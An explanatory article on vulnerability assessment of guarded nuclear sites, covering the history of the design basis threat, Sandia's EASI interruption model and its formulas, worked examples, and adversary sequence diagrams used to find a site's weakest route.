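# Vulnerability assessment and force-on-force testing in nuclear security, and their use as a model for assessing AI

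## What is a vulnerability assessment of a guarded nuclear site, and where did it come from?

A vulnerability assessment is a structured study of whether a nuclear site's defences would defeat a specified attacker and where those defences are weakest. Two American agencies rely on such studies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that run civilian reactors and fuel plants, and the Department of Energy owns the plants and laboratories that make nuclear weapons. Serious attacks are rare and a single success could be a disaster, so neither agency can rely on real attacks to learn whether its fences, alarms and guards are good enough. Instead, analysts describe an attacker, assume that the attack happens, and estimate the chance that the defences would defeat it. Mock attacks on the site, with simulated weapons, then give a partial check on the estimate.

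### The sites, the two attacks and the rule-makers

The Department of Energy's sites hold plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which a capable group could hope to make into a nuclear explosive. *Description of Safeguards Technology and Procedures* (1977), a background paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, lists Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Y-12 plant in Tennessee among the sites with substantial amounts, and both still hold such material. Two private fuel plants have similar stocks under NRC licences: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. Their licences cover plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more in uranium-235.

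At power stations, the fear is radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate damage intended to release radiation. Theft is less of a concern because the fresh fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, and the spent fuel, though it contains plutonium, is so radioactive that OTA thought it hardly an attractive target for thieves. Guards at the fuel plants and weapons sites must prepare for theft as well as sabotage. They have a second chance to stop a thief, who, unlike a saboteur, has to get out again.

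The NRC writes the security rules for the companies it licenses and inspects those companies itself. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 records 162 security inspections that year, including visits to both fuel plants. NRC inspectors also run a mock attack at each site every three years. The Department of Energy writes the rules for its own sites and inspects the contractors who run them. The Defense Department is responsible for nuclear weapons in military custody.

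### The design basis threat

Every assessment starts from the design basis threat, or DBT, which is the official description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. It covers their number, weapons and skills, and whether an insider is helping them. The NRC describes it as a set of "adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms, and tactics". Power stations have one DBT, for radiological sabotage, and the two fuel plants have a further one for theft. The name is modeled on a term from reactor engineering, "design basis accident", which means an accident that the safety systems must be able to handle.

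Safety engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying how often something happens, the chance that it leads to harm, and the size of the harm. OTA described an attempt by the Energy Department's predecessor to apply this formula to nuclear security. The first factor was the main difficulty, because nobody could say how often people would try to raid a nuclear plant. A DBT specifies the attack to assume, so the analyst can set that factor aside and estimate only the second, the chance that such an attack succeeds. A site that scores 0.9 should defeat nine such attacks in ten. The score doesn't measure how likely an attack is, or how the site would fare against a larger force than the DBT describes.

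Where to draw the line is therefore a policy choice, and in 1975 a group of NRC consultants proposed lower and upper limits. They based the lower limit on consequences, reasoning that safeguards need not prevent every bothersome incident. The upper limit was the largest threat that police and intelligence agencies thought credible in a country at civil peace. For larger threats, the consultants looked to contingency planning.

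### Detection, delay and response

A site's physical protection system consists of its sensors, barriers, procedures and guards. Its three functions are detection, delay and response. Detection means noticing an intruder, confirming that the alarm is real and calling the guards, so it depends on the operator who checks a camera as well as on the sensor. Delay means slowing the attackers with walls, doors, locks and distance. Response means guards arriving in sufficient strength and fighting the attackers.

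Detection, delay and response each do little alone. A vault door that takes ten minutes to break through gives the guards ten minutes if an alarm sounds before the attackers start on it, but no time if the alarm sounds after they finish. Attackers can also succeed at a site with excellent sensors if its guards are too far away.

Analysts usually measure a site's protection by its system effectiveness, P_E, the chance that the system defeats an attack. They commonly write it as P_I × P_N. The probability of interruption, P_I, is the chance that guards confront the attackers before they finish, and the probability of neutralization, P_N, is the chance that guards who confront the attackers stop them. A hypothetical site that would interrupt 90 percent of attacks and win 80 percent of the resulting fights has a P_E of 0.72. Both probabilities have to be high, so spending the whole security budget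 on cameras is not enough.

### The steps of an assessment

The order of work has settled into a standard form. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a teaching text from Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons-engineering laboratory in Albuquerque that developed much of the method, treats it as part of a larger cycle in which the same analysis first shapes a site's defences and later judges them. In outline:

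1. Characterize the site. Analysts record the layout, the sensors and barriers, the guard posts, and how people and material move through the place on an ordinary day.
2. Define the threat. They take the attackers from the DBT and consider outsiders, insiders acting alone, and the two working together.
3. Identify the targets. For theft this means the places that hold the material. For sabotage it means the equipment whose loss would damage a reactor or its spent fuel.
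4. Analyse the paths. The analysts chart the layers between the outside world and each target, and ask of each route whether detection would come early enough for the guards to arrive.
5. Estimate the outcome of a fight. The means run from expert opinion and simple arithmetic to computer simulation and live exercises, and the more faithful ones cost more.
6. Upgrade. If the result falls short, the analysts try changes on the model (another sensor, a stronger door, a guard post nearer the target) and compare what each would gain with what it would cost.
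7. Repeat, every year or on some other regular schedule, because equipment, staffing and the official threat all change.

The last few steps repeat, so they need a stopping point. *Physical Security Modeling* (Osborn, 2020), a set of Sandia lecture slides, explains that regulators often set a threshold for P_E and gives 85 percent as an example. The International Training Course defines the P_E of a whole site as the lowest value on any path, so a site with nine well-defended paths and one poorly defended path gets the score of the poorly defended one.

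A vulnerability assessment relies more on judgement than it appears to. Experts choose the model, decide how to represent the building, invent the attack scenarios, pick the performance figures for each sensor and barrier, and interpret the result. The Sandia course text acknowledges this. A P_E of 0.85 depends on many such judgements, so another competent team might well reach a different number.

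### Before the method: guarding by rule

Little of this existed in 1970. After the Second World War, the government's precautions were mainly meant to keep weapons information from the Eastern Bloc, and theft and terrorism were not pressing issues, according to an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which supports journalists. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then opened the nuclear field to private companies, and weapons-usable material began to spread beyond the military.

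Until 1966, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both built the weapons and licensed the industry, gave private licensees no specific rules for protecting the material. Plutonium was worth about $4,550 a pound, and the AEC assumed that owners would take good care of anything so expensive. Then one licensee could not account for a substantial quantity of its material, and the AEC decided that it needed rules, which took effect in July 1970.

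Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), visited three plants to see how the rules were working. GAO's *Improvements Needed in the Program for the Protection of Special Nuclear Material*, published in November 1973, reports that two of the plants had weak barriers, ineffective patrols and alarms, and no plan for what to do if someone tried to take the material. The auditors judged the protection at both inadequate.

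In September 1971, a team of the AEC's own inspectors found that one of these plants complied with the regulations. In June 1972, another team rated its barriers and its storage of material "good" and concluded that its security met or exceeded requirements. GAO passed on its findings that same month, and in July the AEC sent a special inspection, which reported poor supervision of the guards, a vulnerable fence and an alarm that would probably miss an intruder. The inspectors found two breaches of the rules but said the deficiencies GAO had pointed out did not count as noncompliance.

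So a plant could follow the rules and still be easy to rob. AEC inspectors mostly checked whether a licensee had the listed measures, and seldom asked whether the measures would work together against a thief. GAO's auditors tried to answer that second question, arguing that nobody could tell how much a fence mattered without knowing what the whole system had to achieve. A fence is essential if the system must detect anyone who enters the grounds, but it matters much less if the system must protect one building.

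The AEC had not clearly defined the threat that sites had to defend against. Its new draft objectives called for the most sensitive material to be safe from anything short of "a significant armed attack", and GAO asked how large that was. One industry organisation, commenting on the proposed rules, made a similar complaint, objecting to paying for heavy security against "an unnamed and ill-defined threat". GAO wanted more security and the companies wanted less, but neither could argue its case properly until somebody wrote the threat down.

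### Terrorism, theft and the Rosenbaum report

By then the subject had become urgent. In September 1972 Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and eleven Israelis died. Two months later hijackers of an American airliner threatened to crash it into the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. An attempted extortion involving a nuclear bomb followed in 1974, after which the government set up a team of scientists to find and disarm such devices, according to Oman's University of Utah thesis. The nuclear industry also expected to extract plutonium from spent fuel and use it in reactors, which would have put far more plutonium on the roads and in private plants.

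The actual record was mild. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter of OTA's 1977 study of nuclear proliferation, gives an official count of 288 threats and violent incidents at American nuclear facilities and related offices from 1969 to 1975. Of these, 240 were bomb threats and only 12 were forced entries or other breaches of security. OTA had no evidence that any group had tried to get plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon. Terrorists in the previous fifty years had never killed more than 150 people in one incident, though they could have killed more, and some experts inferred that mass murder did not serve their purposes. OTA was reluctant to rely on that history because the industry was about to grow, violence was rising, and a desperate group might behave differently.

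Critics inside and outside government pressed for stronger protection of nuclear material in 1973 and 1974. The sharpest official document was the AEC's own Special Safeguards Study of 29 April 1974, known as the Rosenbaum report after David Rosenbaum, who led it. Much of what is public about it comes from *NRDC Statement Before the Subcommittee on Energy and the Environment* (Tamplin and Cochran, 1976), testimony to the House of Representatives for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The testimony quotes the study's conclusion that the AEC's newly strengthened rules were still inadequate and that "immediate steps should be taken to greatly strengthen the protection" of the material. The study put the threat at 15 highly trained attackers, three of whom might be employees of the target company.

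In October 1974 President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC. Disputes over reactor safety had already damaged the AEC, so criticism of its security was not the only cause. The NRC took over the regulation of private companies. The weapons plants and the research went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The AEC had already made one official responsible for licensees and another for contractors. The Act split these responsibilities between two agencies, which is why two agencies assess nuclear sites today. Congress also told the NRC to spend its first year on a study of safeguards.

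### How many attackers?

The new commission now had to settle the question that its predecessor had avoided, and the answers varied widely.

| Origin | Outside attackers | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Special Safeguards Study, 1974 | 15 in all, highly trained | up to three of the 15 |
| Draft summary of the NRC's safeguards study, by early 1976 | probably 6 to 8, very likely no more than 12 | two or three, acting together |
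| Review of 15 licensed plants, 1976 | three, well armed and trained, perhaps with one insider's help | one, in any job |
| Stronger NRC requirement, by 1977 | several, with automatic weapons and explosives | two or more, in league with the outsiders |

The draft estimate rested on 19 earlier studies and nine interviews with analysts from the FBI, the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the police. This was a reasonable way to collect opinion, but with no nuclear robberies to count, the estimate could hardly be more than that. The 1976 review used the smallest threat in the table, yet *The Non-State Adversary* reports that only 8 of the 15 plants passed. Fewer would surely have passed against 15 attackers, though how many fewer is unknown.

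Tamplin and Cochran emphasized this gap. They were campaigning against plutonium fuel and their testimony is partisan, but they quoted the NRC's own internal papers. The head of the commission's safeguards division wrote in one, dated January 1976, that he could not judge current protection "as adequate or inadequate", and that some or many plants might fail against the lowest threat under consideration. By their account, his staff told them a few weeks later that two guards with pistols and shotguns were enough, because two could beat two attackers and hold off as many as ten until help came.

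Tamplin and Cochran's deeper objection was that defenders of the industry promised to keep the risk acceptably low without saying how low. They asked how many successful thefts per decade would be acceptable. A modern assessment answers part of this by setting the size of the attacking force in the DBT and using a threshold for P_E to limit how often the site may lose to that force. It does not give a rate of thefts per decade, because that also depends on how often people attack, which the method leaves out.

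Blair and Brewer (1977) complained, with some justification, that policy and research had concentrated almost exclusively on terrorists who make bombs from stolen material. OTA treated reactor sabotage as peripheral to its study, and in the mid-1970s power stations had looser security rules than plants with weapons-usable material. The separate DBT for sabotage, which now covers every American power reactor, addresses much of that complaint.

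### Sandia and the first models

Once the enemy was defined, an agency could require a result from licensees instead of a list of equipment. OTA expected regulation to move that way, so that a licensee would have to show that its material was secure and "not just behind an 8 ft. high fence". The idea had support in industry because it left companies free to choose their own means. But the regulator would need a consistent way to determine whether a site's security worked. Previously, it had relied on the judgement of individual reviewers.

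Much of the technical response came from Sandia National Laboratories, which had protected nuclear weapons for years. *Physical Protection*, a short history by two Sandia staff members, Myre and de Montmollin, dates serious concern about nuclear facilities to around 1972. *1970s*, Sandia's own chronology, describes the laboratory's research and training programme against terrorism as a response to the Munich Olympics attack. Sandia's managers were also looking for work outside weapons design, because budget cuts were about to eliminate a tenth of the staff. Its engineers adapted the vehicles, convoy procedures and radio links they had built for weapons shipments, then developed and tested barriers, perimeter alarms and entry controls, and published the results in handbooks. The tests were as important for assessment as for construction, because an analyst calculating whether guards will arrive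 in time must know how long a given wall delays an intruder and how often a given sensor detects one. Before the 1970s there was little systematic data on either.

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, introduced one of the first models to use such numbers, the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It ran on a hand-held programmable calculator and gave the probability that guards would interrupt attackers on a single route into a site. Bennett and Sasser (1978), in *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators*, written for the NRC, published versions that kept the data in memory. An analyst could then change one figure, such as the guards' response time, and see the effect without keying in everything again, as earlier versions had required. The Hewlett-Packard version could handle a route with up to 22 tasks and 22 sensors.

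Bennett and Sasser offered EASI for quick, first-order estimates and stated its limits. The program assumed that arriving guards could at least delay the attackers until more help came, so it covered interruption but left the outcome of the fight to other methods. The user had to make sure that the figures suited the site and the expected threat, and also had to identify the route to analyze. If the user overlooked the easiest route, the result would make the site look safer than it was. Computer codes that search many routes at once reduced that risk. Osborn lists SAVI as the example from the 1980s and ASSESS as the example from the 1990s.

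## When does an alarm come early enough to stop an attack?

An analyst using EASI estimates the probability of interruption, P_I, by comparing two timelines. The attackers' timeline lists each task and how long it takes: getting through the fence, crossing the open ground, opening a door, crossing a room, and doing the damage. The defenders' timeline starts later, with the first alarm that leads an operator to call the guards, and ends when enough guards are in place to confront the attackers. Its length is the response force time.

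The International Training Course includes in response force time the time for the signal to reach the control room, for the operator to judge whether the alarm is real and contact the guards, and for the guards to collect weapons, start vehicles, travel and deploy. Guards stationed two minutes away may well have a response force time of four minutes.

The guards interrupt the attack if they arrive before the attackers finish. Time that the attackers spent before the alarm doesn't help the guards, so an alarm comes early enough only if the attackers' remaining task time exceeds the response force time. This is called the principle of timely detection.

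### The critical detection point

The course text works through an imaginary attack on a pump, in which the guards need 120 seconds to respond. Each alarm, if it sounds at all, sounds as the attackers finish the task.

| Task | Seconds needed | Chance of detection | Seconds left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the fence | 6 | 0.1 | 308 |
| Get through the outer door | 84 | 0.6 | 224 |
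| Get through a wall | 120 | 0.7 | 104 |
| Get through the inner door | 84 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Destroy the pump | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |

The attackers at this site are certain to set off an alarm, because the water pressure falls when the pump fails. But guards who set out at that point arrive two minutes after the attackers have succeeded, even though the whole attack takes 314 seconds, well over twice the response force time. The total attack time and the certainty of an alarm therefore make the site look safer than it is.

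The last column shows which alarms come early enough. The outer door is the last place where detection leaves more than 120 seconds, so it is the critical detection point. P_I is the chance that at least one sensor up to and including that point detects the attackers, so the better sensors further in don't affect it. The fence sensor misses the attackers with probability 0.9 and the door sensor with probability 0.4, so both miss with probability 0.36, and P_I is 0.64.

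Delay before detection is as useless as detection that comes too late. Suppose the owner installs a fence that takes attackers ten minutes to get through, but its sensor still trips only once they are through. The values in the last column don't change, and P_I stays at 0.64. The course text says a strong fence might deter some attackers, but its model leaves out deterrence.

The position of a sensor can therefore matter as much as its quality. If the wall alarm sounded when the attackers started on the wall, they would still have 224 seconds of work left. The alarm would then be early enough to count, and P_I would rise to 0.892 with the same wall, guards and detector sensitivity.

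The course's own upgrade cuts the response time to 40 seconds, makes the pump take 50 seconds to destroy, and raises the probability of detection at the outer door to 0.9. Together these changes bring P_I to 0.9973, though according to the text the site probably doesn't need all three. The better door sensor alone gives 0.91. The faster response alone gives 0.892, and so do the 30 extra seconds at the pump, because the attackers then still need 134 seconds after the wall and an alarm there comes in time.

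Sandia's trainees do this arithmetic in a spreadsheet called VEASI, for Very-simplified EASI. It treats every time as fixed, so a small change in response time can change P_I sharply. In the pump example, P_I is 0.892 if the guards need 100 seconds and 0.64 if they need 120. In another of the course's examples, P_I is 0.6 for any response of four to six minutes and zero at seven, because the attackers have six and a half minutes of work left when the only useful sensor trips. Adding a fence sensor with a detection probability of 0.9 raises P_I to 0.96, and it is still 0.90 if the guards take eight minutes.

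### The EASI formulas

Guards don't take exactly 120 seconds to respond every time, and attackers' times vary more. The original EASI therefore gives each attacker task, and the guards' response, an average time and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the times vary around the average. Bennett and Sasser describe the method in three steps.

For each sensor, the chance of an alarm is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the message gets through to the guards:

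P(A) = P(D) × P(C)

Next comes the chance that the guards arrive in time if that sensor raises the alarm, written P(R|A). Let μ be the attackers' average remaining time minus the guards' average response time, so that a positive μ means the guards usually win the race. Let σ be the standard deviation of that difference, which comes from adding the variances (the squared standard deviations) of the remaining tasks and of the response, and taking the square root. EASI assumes that the difference follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and approximates the chance that it is above zero:

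P(R|A) ≈ e^(1.7μ/σ) ÷ (1 + e^(1.7μ/σ))

If the two sides would on average finish together, μ is zero and the formula gives one half.

The last step adds up the sensors. The guards need only one alarm, and the earliest is the most useful, so each sensor contributes the chance that it is the first to raise the alarm times the chance that guards then arrive in time. For three sensors:

P_I = P(A₁)P(R|A₁) + [1 − P(A₁)]P(A₂)P(R|A₂) + [1 − P(A₁)][1 − P(A₂)]P(A₃)P(R|A₃)

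The formulas assume independence in three places. The variances add only if the time taken on one task is unrelated to the time taken on the next. The race formula requires that the attackers' pace has no effect on the guards'. Multiplying the chances of missed alarms is correct only if one sensor's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The calculators are no longer used, but *EASI Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, reprints the formulas.

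### The 1978 example

In Bennett and Sasser's first example, a lone saboteur attacks an imaginary plant. The saboteur gets through a fence (2 minutes on average), crosses open ground under a television camera (2 minutes), forces a locked outer door (3 minutes), goes down a corridor (half a minute), forces an inner door (3 minutes) and reaches the target 0.1 minutes later. The camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting the saboteur, and in the example, detection happens halfway across the open ground. Each door has a sensor with a 0.97 chance of detecting the saboteur when the door opens. Messages get through with probability 0.9, and the guards take an average of 4 minutes to respond, with a standard deviation of 0.16 minutes.

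| Sensor | Minutes left | Chance it raises the first alarm | Chance guards then arrive in time | Contribution to P_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 7.6 | 0.270 | 1.000 | 0.270 |
| Outer door | 3.6 | 0.637 | 0.128 | 0.082 |
| Inner door | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The total is 0.352. The outer door shows how the race formula works. When that door opens, the saboteur needs another 3.6 minutes and the guards need 4, so μ is −0.4. The standard deviations of the remaining tasks are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.02, which combine with the guards' 0.16 to give a σ of 0.355. The guards are usually too late, but about one time in eight they are quick enough, or the saboteur slow enough, for them to arrive in time. (The exact normal curve gives 0.130 where the approximation gives 0.128, a difference that nobody need worry about.)

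So a site with two excellent sensors scores only 0.35, because its score depends mostly on a poor camera. Bennett and Sasser's calculator programs showed this by working backwards from the target and pausing at each sensor to display the running result: practically zero at the inner door, 0.112 at the outer door and 0.352 at the camera. The increase at each sensor is what that sensor adds to the score.

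To find out what to fix, Bennett and Sasser tried a better camera and a faster response. The same formulas give the other rows.

| Change | P_I |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Camera detects with probability 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Guards respond in 2 minutes | 0.91 |
| A further 3-minute door in the corridor | 0.91 |
| 3 more minutes at the fence | 0.35 |
| Outer-door sensor trips when the saboteur starts on the door | 0.91 |

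The fence makes no difference because the saboteur gets through it before any sensor can detect the intrusion. Three very different measures reach 0.91 because each leaves enough time after the outer-door alarm for the guards to arrive. None does better, because the inner-door alarm still comes too late and there is a 9 percent chance that neither earlier sensor alerts the guards. Changing when the door sensor trips would probably be the cheapest of the three, though EASI doesn't include costs.

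The second example is a theft at a similar plant, where a 4-minute response already gives a P_I of 0.91. When the thieves open the outer door, they still need 9.2 minutes, including 2.5 minutes to get out. Halving the response time raises P_I to 0.98.

### What the spread in times does to the answer

If the times in the saboteur example were fixed, only the camera would count, and P_I would be 0.27 with the same chance of communication. EASI gives 0.35 because it includes the chance that the guards occasionally arrive in time after the outer-door alarm.

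Variation in the times can also lower P_I. *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia exercise for trainees, describes an attack in eight tasks against guards who take 146 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 44. The critical detection point is at the fourth task, where the attackers have 164 seconds left. If the times were fixed, guards alerted at that point would always arrive 18 seconds early, and P_I would be about 0.78. EASI gives 0.54 because guards whose times vary this much often arrive too late.

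The course text advises anyone using fixed times to enter a response time that the guards can meet on nearly every occasion, rather than their average. This is prudent, but it can make the estimate too low. If the analyst enters 190 seconds in the 2011 exercise, which the guards would beat about five times in six, only detection at the outer wall would come early enough. The chance of that is 1 percent, so P_I falls to 0.01. The analysis has now produced P_I values of 0.78, 0.54 and 0.01 for the same guards and attackers. To interpret a P_I, a reader needs to know the response time used and whether it was an average or a cautious planning figure.

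The trainees then improve the site. Cutting the response time to 90 seconds moves the critical detection point one task later in the attack and raises P_I to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. Adding a fence sensor after that leaves it at 0.99.

### Where the inputs come from

These results all depend on the figures used for detection, delay and response. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes guidance for governments and plant operators, describes current practice in *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, issued in July 2025. Operators test their equipment and people, store the results in a data library, and use them to model the site.

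In the Sandia course, the detection probability is the product of three probabilities: that the sensor responds to an intruder, that the signal reaches the control room, and that the operator judges it correctly. If those are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.9, the detection probability is about 0.85. A tired operator can therefore lower the detection probability even when the sensor is good.

Testers estimate the sensor's share by repeatedly sending people through its field. The IAEA gives the number of trials needed for a pass-or-fail test that allows no misses. To show a detection probability of 0.90 with 95 percent confidence, a sensor must detect 29 intrusions in a row, because a sensor with a true probability of 0.90 would do so less than 5 percent of the time. Showing 0.95 takes 59 detections in a row. A sensor with a true probability of 0.97, like the door sensors in the 1978 example, would fail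 the 0.90 test more often than not, because a single miss in 29 trials is enough to fail. Showing 0.97 would take 99 detections in a row. The IAEA calls the method practical only where the true probability is close to 100 percent.

Barriers are more expensive to test, because the test usually destroys them. Testers install the barrier in a realistic setting, attack it with tools that the design basis threat allows, and average the time it takes to get through over several attempts. Budgets limit how often they can do this, especially with explosives. Response times come from drills in which guards on their normal shift react to an alarm, ideally without knowing the scenario beforehand. The IAEA wants these drills repeated for different attacks, and wants tests run at different times of day and night and in varying conditions.

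Where nobody has run a test, analysts borrow results from the military, vendors or national laboratories, or ask experts. The standard deviations are probably the weakest inputs. According to the course text, tests rarely produce enough data to show how delay times are distributed, and its exercise data set every standard deviation at 30 percent of the average. A note in the same data explains that the course chose the three-minute response time "to get results that are more than PI=0". That is reasonable in a classroom, but an analyst at a real site has to use the guards' actual response time.

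Even a well-tested figure has to fit the attack under study, as Bennett noted in 1977. A door delays a person with a crowbar and a trained team for different lengths of time, and figures measured on a clear day may not hold in fog.

### When the inputs are uncertain

EASI's standard deviations describe how times vary from one attack to the next, but they don't account for errors in the analyst's estimates of the average times. EASI assigns no standard deviation to the detection probabilities.

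How much an error in these estimates matters depends on how close the race is. In the saboteur example, an error of 0.1 in the camera's detection probability changes P_I by about 0.08. A 10 percent error in the guards' average response time is only 24 seconds, but it changes P_I much more. P_I is 0.59 if they take 3.6 minutes and 0.28 if they take 4.4. An average from a handful of drill runs could easily be off by that much. If the outer-door alarm had left the guards ten minutes, a 24-second error would make little difference.

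Several researchers have tried to show how uncertain P_I is. *Adversary Path Analysis of a Physical Protection Design Using a Stochastic Approach* objects that EASI's P_I has no measure of confidence, and offers software that repeats the calculation with randomly drawn inputs. *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance*, a 2014 summary from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), describes a similar approach by Terao and Suzuki. They gave detection, communication and timely arrival each a probability distribution at ten barriers of an imaginary plant, then ran 5,000 trials to get a range of values for P_I. Tsvetkov simulates the guards' response time and the intruders' remaining time, then compares them from the critical detection point onwards.

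A range conveys uncertainty better than a single figure, and it would show a manager that 0.35 might be 0.28 or 0.59. But it reflects only the uncertainties the analyst thought to include. If the tests overrated a sensor because the testers always walked upright in daylight, 5,000 trials will still cluster around the wrong answer.

### Sensors that fail together

The course defines two events as independent if neither affects the chance of the other. If two sensors each detect half of all intruders and their detections are independent, together they detect 75 percent. If both fail in the same heavy rain and are otherwise reliable, they detect only 50 percent, so the second sensor adds nothing.

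EASI has a version of this problem. Its formulas apply the 0.9 chance of communication separately to each sensor, as though the guards' radio could fail for the camera's alarm and then work for the door's. That may be fair if a message is garbled, but if the radio is dead, every alarm fails with it. In the saboteur example with a 2-minute response, treating communication as one shared event lowers P_I from 0.91 to 0.88. The gap widens as more sensors raise alarms in time. If all three did, EASI's formulas would give 0.99, but P_I could not exceed 0.90 with a shared radio that works nine times in ten.

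An operator who dismisses alarms after a night of false ones undermines every sensor at once, as does an intruder who has tampered with the alarm network. The IAEA now asks evaluators to consider attacks that combine computer intrusion with physical entry. Testing sensors one at a time can't expose these shared weaknesses, so the IAEA also recommends testing connected elements and the whole system.

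Dependence between the attackers' task times seems to matter less. A skilled team is likely to be fast at everything, so its task times rise and fall together. In the saboteur example, complete dependence between task times would raise P_I only from 0.35 to 0.38.

### Attackers who change pace

EASI takes each task's time and detection probability as the analyst enters them, but attackers can choose between going slowly and quietly or quickly and noisily. If they can guess where the critical detection point is, they can go quietly until they reach it, since up to then the danger is being detected and time hardly matters. They can then hurry without worrying about noise, because an alarm can no longer bring the guards in time.

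The pump example shows the first half of this. If the attackers try to pass as employees at the outer door instead of forcing it, they get through in 20 seconds instead of 84, according to the course's figures. Saving time at this stage doesn't help them, and the chance of detection rises from 0.6 to 0.9. As a result, P_I rises from 0.64 to 0.91.

Speed matters more in the later stages. If the 1978 saboteur did everything after the camera in half the expected time, the guards would usually be too late even when the camera raised the alarm, and P_I would fall from 0.35 to about 0.06. In effect, this would move the critical detection point back towards the fence. An analyst who entered average times for a careful intruder would miss this.

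Sandia's analysts knew about the problem early. *Automated Approach to Nuclear Facility Safeguards Effectiveness Evaluation*, a paper from about 1977, describes a computer routine that searched for routes on which attackers first minimise their chance of detection and then minimise their time. The course text assumes attackers behave the same way. A simpler precaution is to give every barrier its shortest plausible delay and every sensor its lowest plausible detection probability. This understates the defence, because an intruder can seldom be both as fast and as quiet as possible, but that is the safer error. It also assumes that the analyst has chosen the right route from the hundreds at a typical site.

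## How do analysts find the weakest route into a site?

Attackers can take each of the hundreds of routes to a target by force, by stealth, or by deceit (passing as people who belong there). Live tests can cover only a few of these combinations, because realistic tests are expensive and the sites hold sensitive material, according to *SAVI* (1989), Sandia National Laboratories' manual for a program that scores routes. Analysts therefore chart the routes and calculate P_I for each one.

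### The adversary sequence diagram

The chart, an adversary sequence diagram, shows a site as layers around a target, with all the ways through each layer. The International Training Course teaches trainees to draw one in five steps:

1. Divide the site into areas, one inside another, starting with the world outside the fence.
2. List the ways through the protection layer between each area and the next. Each way through is an element, such as a gate, a door or a wall.
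3. Add the targets. Targets with different protection may need separate diagrams, though analysts often save work by studying only the worst case.
4. Simplify, by merging elements with identical protection and dropping any layer that offers little.
5. Give each element a code, such as DOR 1 for a door or SUR 2 for a wall, and draw the lines that connect it to the areas on either side, so that software can follow the routes.

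The target in the course's sample facility is a floor vault.

| Layer | Elements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to limited area | Gate; fence | 2 |
| Limited area to protected area | Personnel portal; vehicle portal; double fence with sensors | 3 |
| Protected area to building | West door; east door; outer wall | 3 |
| Building to controlled room | Door; wall | 2 |
| Controlled room to target enclosure | Door; wall or roof | 2 |
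| Target enclosure to target | Floor vault | 1 |

Attackers must get through one element in each layer, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 72 ways in. Thieves also need a way out, and any way in can be combined with any way out, which makes 72² = 5,184 round trips. If the guards plan to stop thieves before they take the material, the analyst needs to consider only the 72 ways in.

Attackers don't always have to pass through every area. In a second version of the facility, the building and the target enclosure share a wall, so attackers who break through it skip the controlled room. They can reach that wall in 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways, which raises the total to 90 ways in and 8,100 round trips.

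Simplifying the model reduces the number of routes. If the east and west doors have identical protection, the analyst can treat them as one, and if the outer fence and gate offer little protection, the analyst can leave out the first layer. Together these changes cut the original 72 routes to 24.

### Scoring every route

*A Path Enumeration Program (ENUMPTH) for Physical Protection Effectiveness Evaluation* (Hall, 1978) described an early Sandia program that searched a site, represented as up to 100 points, for the routes with the lowest chance of interruption. SAVI later did this on a desktop computer. The International Training Course used a teaching program called PANL because the codes the Department of Energy used took too long to learn. Sandia's *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption*, another training program, extends VEASI from one route to a whole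 diagram.

An analyst using PANL enters a chance of detection and a delay for every credible way of attacking each element. With two ways of attacking each element, the sample facility's 72 routes allow 72 × 2⁶ = 4,608 different attacks.

SAVI and PANL reduce this work by assuming that attackers know the site's protection and exploit it perfectly, minimizing their chance of detection until the critical detection point and then moving as fast as possible. The analysis therefore needs only the lowest chance of detection at each element before that point and the shortest delay at each element after it.

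SAVI calculates P_I for every route in this way and lists the ten routes with the lowest values. If two routes tie, the one that leaves the guards less time to spare ranks as weaker.

SAVI assigns a wall the delay of its weakest part and the detection probability of its least-monitored part, even if those are in different places. The modeled attack can therefore be harder to stop than any real one.

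### Why the weakest route sets the score

The site's P_I is the P_I of its weakest route. An invented example on the sample facility, without the shared wall, shows why. Suppose that on every route, an alarm at the building's doors or outer wall is the last to come early enough, so only the first three layers count. The chances of detection are:

- 0.1 at the fence and 0.2 at the gate
- 0.5 at the personnel portal, 0.6 at the vehicle portal and 0.7 at the double fence
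- 0.5 at the west door, 0.6 at the east door and 0.8 at the outer wall

Attackers who take the fence, the personnel portal and the west door go undetected with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, so P_I on that route is 0.775. The average over all 72 routes is 0.88. If a regulator required 0.85, the site's average would pass but its weakest route would fail. The course text assumes that attackers look for weak security and can find it. The average would be the right figure if they chose a route at random.

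The weakest-route rule also determines what an upgrade is worth.

| Change | Site's P_I | Weakest route afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.775 | Fence, personnel portal, west door |
| Fence detects with probability 0.9 | 0.80 | Gate, personnel portal, west door |
| West door detects with probability 0.9 | 0.82 | Fence, personnel portal, east door |
| Personnel portal detects with probability 0.9 | 0.82 | Fence, vehicle portal, west door |
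| Both doors detect with probability 0.8 | 0.91 | Fence, personnel portal, either door or the wall |
| Both doors detect with probability 0.9 | 0.91 | Fence, personnel portal, outer wall |

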